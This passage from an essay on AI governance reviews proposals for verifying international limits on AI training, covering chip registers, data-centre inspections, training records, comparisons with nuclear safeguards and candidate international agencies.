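A drone that waits for a person to approve each target can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the need for approval. A model's capabilities are also hard to check. A model that knows enough about viruses to help design a vaccine may also help someone make a weapon, and tests for such dangers are still unreliable. Fujimoto and Benz add that researchers can't yet examine a model's inner workings well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

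A limit on training runs or chips only sets a number, as the naval powers did for battleship tonnage, so it does not require separating military from civilian work. But battleships had no civilian use, whereas the same chips can serve drug research, online shopping and military planning, so a low limit would be expensive for the whole economy.

Most proposals still concentrate on chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that advanced AI chips are specialised and, in large numbers, bulky, while algorithms and data take up almost no space, and electricity and water have countless other uses. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating these chips the way governments treat enriched uranium.

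### Registers, inspections and reports

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight detailed proposals for enforcing an AI agreement. It divides enforcement into tracking new chips, monitoring known chips and finding hidden ones.

A **chip register** would give each advanced chip an identity at the factory and record its movements through testing, packaging, sale and installation. Such a register is feasible because few companies make the essential parts and equipment. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the controlled goods in the nuclear trade each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply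 chain have one to three. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at those plants.

**Data-centre inspection** would check what the chips are doing. Inspectors could install cameras, power meters, or devices that intercept the data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method that reveals less to inspectors. A device records the time and a short code, or fingerprint, for everything that enters or leaves the data centre. If inspectors later ask about a particular job, the operator has to produce data that match the fingerprints.

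The operator would still have to let inspectors examine some of its work without revealing its models. Baker and colleagues suggest running these checks on a small group of computers that both sides have secured. The X-ray scanner at the Votkinsk missile plant served the same purpose.

**Records of training runs** would let inspectors check a developer's account of how it made a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes a simple log of jobs, which an operator could probably fake, from a full transcript, which includes the training data, the settings and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors could resume training from one saved copy and check whether they get the next one.

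Repeating a computation exactly is hard because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Baker and colleagues studied the simpler case of rerunning a finished model and concluded that exact repetition is feasible if both sides use the same random choices, groups of inputs and rounding rules.

Inspectors would also need to know that the developer had reported everything. They could compare the work it declared with the work its chips could have done. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 100 days they could do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If the declared jobs account for only 70 days of work, the chips could have done about 10²⁵ operations in the other 30 days. That is roughly half the computation that Belfield gives for training GPT-4, OpenAI's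 leading model of 2023.

Even honest accounts would not match exactly, because chips work at different speeds on different jobs. An error of 10 per cent in this example could hide 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The IAEA has the same problem at large plutonium plants.

Much of the technology for these checks is not ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 methods and finds that those most useful for a treaty tend to be the least developed. For example, software can identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from power use and other signals, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Governments could require such chips while chip-making remains concentrated, but Ansari estimates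 that this concentration could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one.

Governments could start sooner with methods that rely on people. Baker and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using national intelligence agencies. These methods need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

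### Where the likeness to nuclear accounting ends

Chip registers and data-centre inspections borrow heavily from IAEA safeguards, and the resemblance is closest at the start of the process.

| Step | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what amount matters | 8 kg of plutonium, a figure that hardly changes | An amount of computation, which falls as training methods improve |
| List the stock | Operators declare it by weight | Owners could declare it chip by chip |
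| Follow transfers | Records, backed by radiation detectors | Records only, since chips are not radioactive |
| Check declared sites | Count, weigh, seal and film | Count and film, then establish what the chips computed |
| Find hidden sites | Environmental samples can reveal enrichment | Satellites can find large data centres but may miss small ones |
| Undo a violation | Inspectors can recover and seal the material | Copies of the model may survive anywhere |

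Chips are in one way easier to account for than plutonium, because they don't get stuck in pipes or change weight, but there are a great many of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Most of the rest probably have traceable owners too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred data centres with 10,000 chips each. Epoch AI had traced just 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings, though it had looked only for large sites.

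Nuclear inspectors can measure the mix of isotopes in a sample to learn something about its past, and can sometimes reconstruct events months later. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that AI capabilities offer nothing equivalent to measure, and a chip looks the same after training a forbidden model as it did before. Even if AI inspectors know where a chip is, they therefore need continuous records to learn what it has been used for.

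The largest difference is in finding hidden sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on such a small building. In one test, software examining satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. Power records would not single out these smaller sites, because perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 data centres use more than a tenth of a megawatt, as do many ordinary businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government tried to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, others could not rule out its existence.

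How much this matters depends on where a treaty sets its limit. The table shows how long different numbers of H100s would take to reach three limits, at the speed assumed above.

| Limit on a training run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

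Each of these limits appears in at least one of the eight proposals. A government could break the strictest in a month at a site that satellites would probably miss. The loosest would be much easier to police, because breaking it would take a very large site or many years, but it would allow training runs fifty times the size of GPT-4's. A strict treaty would therefore be hard to check from a distance.

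The choice gets harder over time. As methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computation, so a treaty would have to keep lowering its limit to forbid that capability. Developers are also learning to train models across distant sites over ordinary internet connections. Start-ups have done this with models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), though Ansari notes that it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the most advanced systems.

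*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring declared chips cannot rule out small secret data centres. Monitoring would still keep forbidden methods out of the largest data centres, where they could achieve the most. A hidden site also needs builders, suppliers and engineers, any of whom might reveal it. They are more likely to expose a site with 100,000 chips than one that fits in a shipping container.

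A nuclear inspector who finds missing plutonium may be able to recover it, but a trained model is a file, and anyone who copies it can run it without repeating the training. Some developers publish **open-weight** models, which anyone can download and modify. Modifying one typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train it. Ansari cites research finding that Chinese developers, who publish many of the strongest open-weight models, have come close to matching leading American systems within months of those systems' release. A limit on new training runs would therefore have to take effect before a dangerous capability first appeared, or within a few months afterwards.

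### Who would run the system

Several writers have proposed an international agency or framework, with very different powers.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would promote research and sharing, set safeguards and monitor whether governments apply them. It would begin with shared tests of advanced models and later try out inspections of data centres. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar exports of the best chips to any country whose regulation the agency had not certified. This resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries accepted inspection partly to get access to civilian technology.

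*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" for AI training. An oversight body would set the limit on computation and approve hardware that enforces it. In one version, each chip would stop after a certain amount of work until its owner obtained a new licence, which the authorities could refuse. The IAEA, by contrast, cannot switch off a reactor.

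The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Its technical body would watch chip use continuously and rerun declared jobs to check them. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to turn those chips off and let inspectors confirm that the chips stayed off.

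*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's proposal that the United Nations convene an AI agency, with the United States and China starting negotiations at once so that it could exist by 2028. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a largely Chinese group, also favours a UN-centred system. It gives as much attention to poorer countries' access to AI as to safety, and mentions China's plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization. It criticises export controls, the main penalty in Belfield's scheme.

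That disagreement may be harder to settle than the technical ones. Control over chip exports gives an agency a way to punish violations without going through the Security Council, but the penalty would come from the United States and a few allies. China would have reason to see the agency as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, as a way to make an American lead permanent. Some engineers suggest requiring all or most of a group of governments to approve licences for large training runs. Requiring unanimity would bring back the veto, while under majority rule China or the United States could be outvoted.

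AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, relies on deterrence as well as rules. In it, governments delay AI that surpasses humans until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up. They deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", modelled on nuclear deterrence. Publishing the research would make secret projects less valuable but easier to start.

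### How researchers use the nuclear comparison

Critics often say that AI and nuclear weapons are too different for the comparison to help. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and safety rules within countries.

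Hatz found that many of these authors used the nuclear comparison for purposes other than finding an institution to copy. Some borrowed concepts such as deterrence to describe rivalry over AI more precisely. Others looked for mistakes to avoid, such as a plan that locks in one country's advantage. Still others showed that governments had once seriously discussed radical ideas, including international ownership of a technology, so that similar ideas for AI would get a hearing. The comparison can serve all these purposes even where the technologies differ, and finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI can also be useful.

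This is a fair answer to critics who reject the comparison altogether. But Hatz selected works that use nuclear history to make recommendations, so the review can show how they use that history but not whether their advice is good, or whether their authors would have learned more from another technology. Hatz acknowledges the related problem that the nuclear age happened only once and nobody can rerun it under different conditions.

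The objections are more serious for anyone who does want to copy the IAEA.

Governments built the first atomic bombs, while private companies lead in AI. Belfield argues that an agreement would still only need to cover the 5 to 10 largest companies. Inspectors can work in private plants, as they do under the chemical weapons treaty, although chemical companies stood to lose exports if they refused. An AI company whose government stays out of a treaty might instead gain customers.

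AI also has much wider civilian value than enriched uranium, so limiting it would sacrifice more benefits. Advocates of limits reply that a high limit would affect almost no users. That is true today, but only while the limit stays high, and it would have to fall as methods improve.

The objection that AI models can be copied has the weakest reply. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that would encrypt a model during training, so that nobody could run it elsewhere without a key from an oversight body. This might stop thieves, but it would not stop the developer from misusing the model on its own computers, and it would not affect models that are already public.

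The **speed of change** is also a problem for slow institutions. The computation used for the most advanced models has doubled about every six months, while the system of nuclear controls took decades to build. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest letting an expert panel revise the limits, as the European Union can already do under its AI law. Rival states would find this harder than EU members, because each revision could favour one of them.

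Finally, governments **do not agree on the harm** AI could cause. Aguirre (2026) reports in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that 22 countries declared in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control, and that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it the next day. But Baker and colleagues argue that a severe shock can quickly change minds, as the Cuban missile crisis did. Even agreement on the harm may not be enough, since the Baruch Plan failed after Hiroshima.

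### Aviation, banking and encryption

Civil aviation may be a better precedent than nuclear history for governing some of AI's risks. The International Civil Aviation Organization leaves governments to apply its standards at home, and investigators study accidents to help prevent similar ones. An AI body of this kind would check national regulators, so it would not need its own inspectors in every data centre. Some of the work Hatz reviewed recommends reporting AI accidents and near misses as aviation does.

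Aviation works this way partly because no country gains when its airliners crash. But a country might gain a great deal from secretly training a better military model, in which case shared standards would not be enough. Aviation regulators also have decades of accident records, and Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that AI developers have no comparable history for calculating risks.

Banking rules are designed for customers who try to cheat. Governments in the Financial Action Task Force agree on common measures against money laundering and review one another's performance, without a formal treaty. Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and companies that rent out computing power could do something similar. But just as criminals split large payments into small ones to avoid reports, a developer could split a training run among several suppliers. By one calculation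 that Ansari cites, the run that produced BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, could have been disguised as 58 smaller jobs. Checks by suppliers would also miss organisations that own their chips, including most armed forces.

Encryption is a closer precedent for software that anyone can copy. The United States long restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, but largely gave up around 2000, after the software had spread worldwide. Vermeer's study for RAND compared AI with encryption, the internet, genetic engineering and nuclear technology. It found that none fits completely and that the most useful precedent depends on which risks turn out to be real. If the main danger comes from models that people can already download, the history of encryption suggests that export controls will not contain it. If it comes from future models that need huge data centres,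 governments still have physical sites to inspect.
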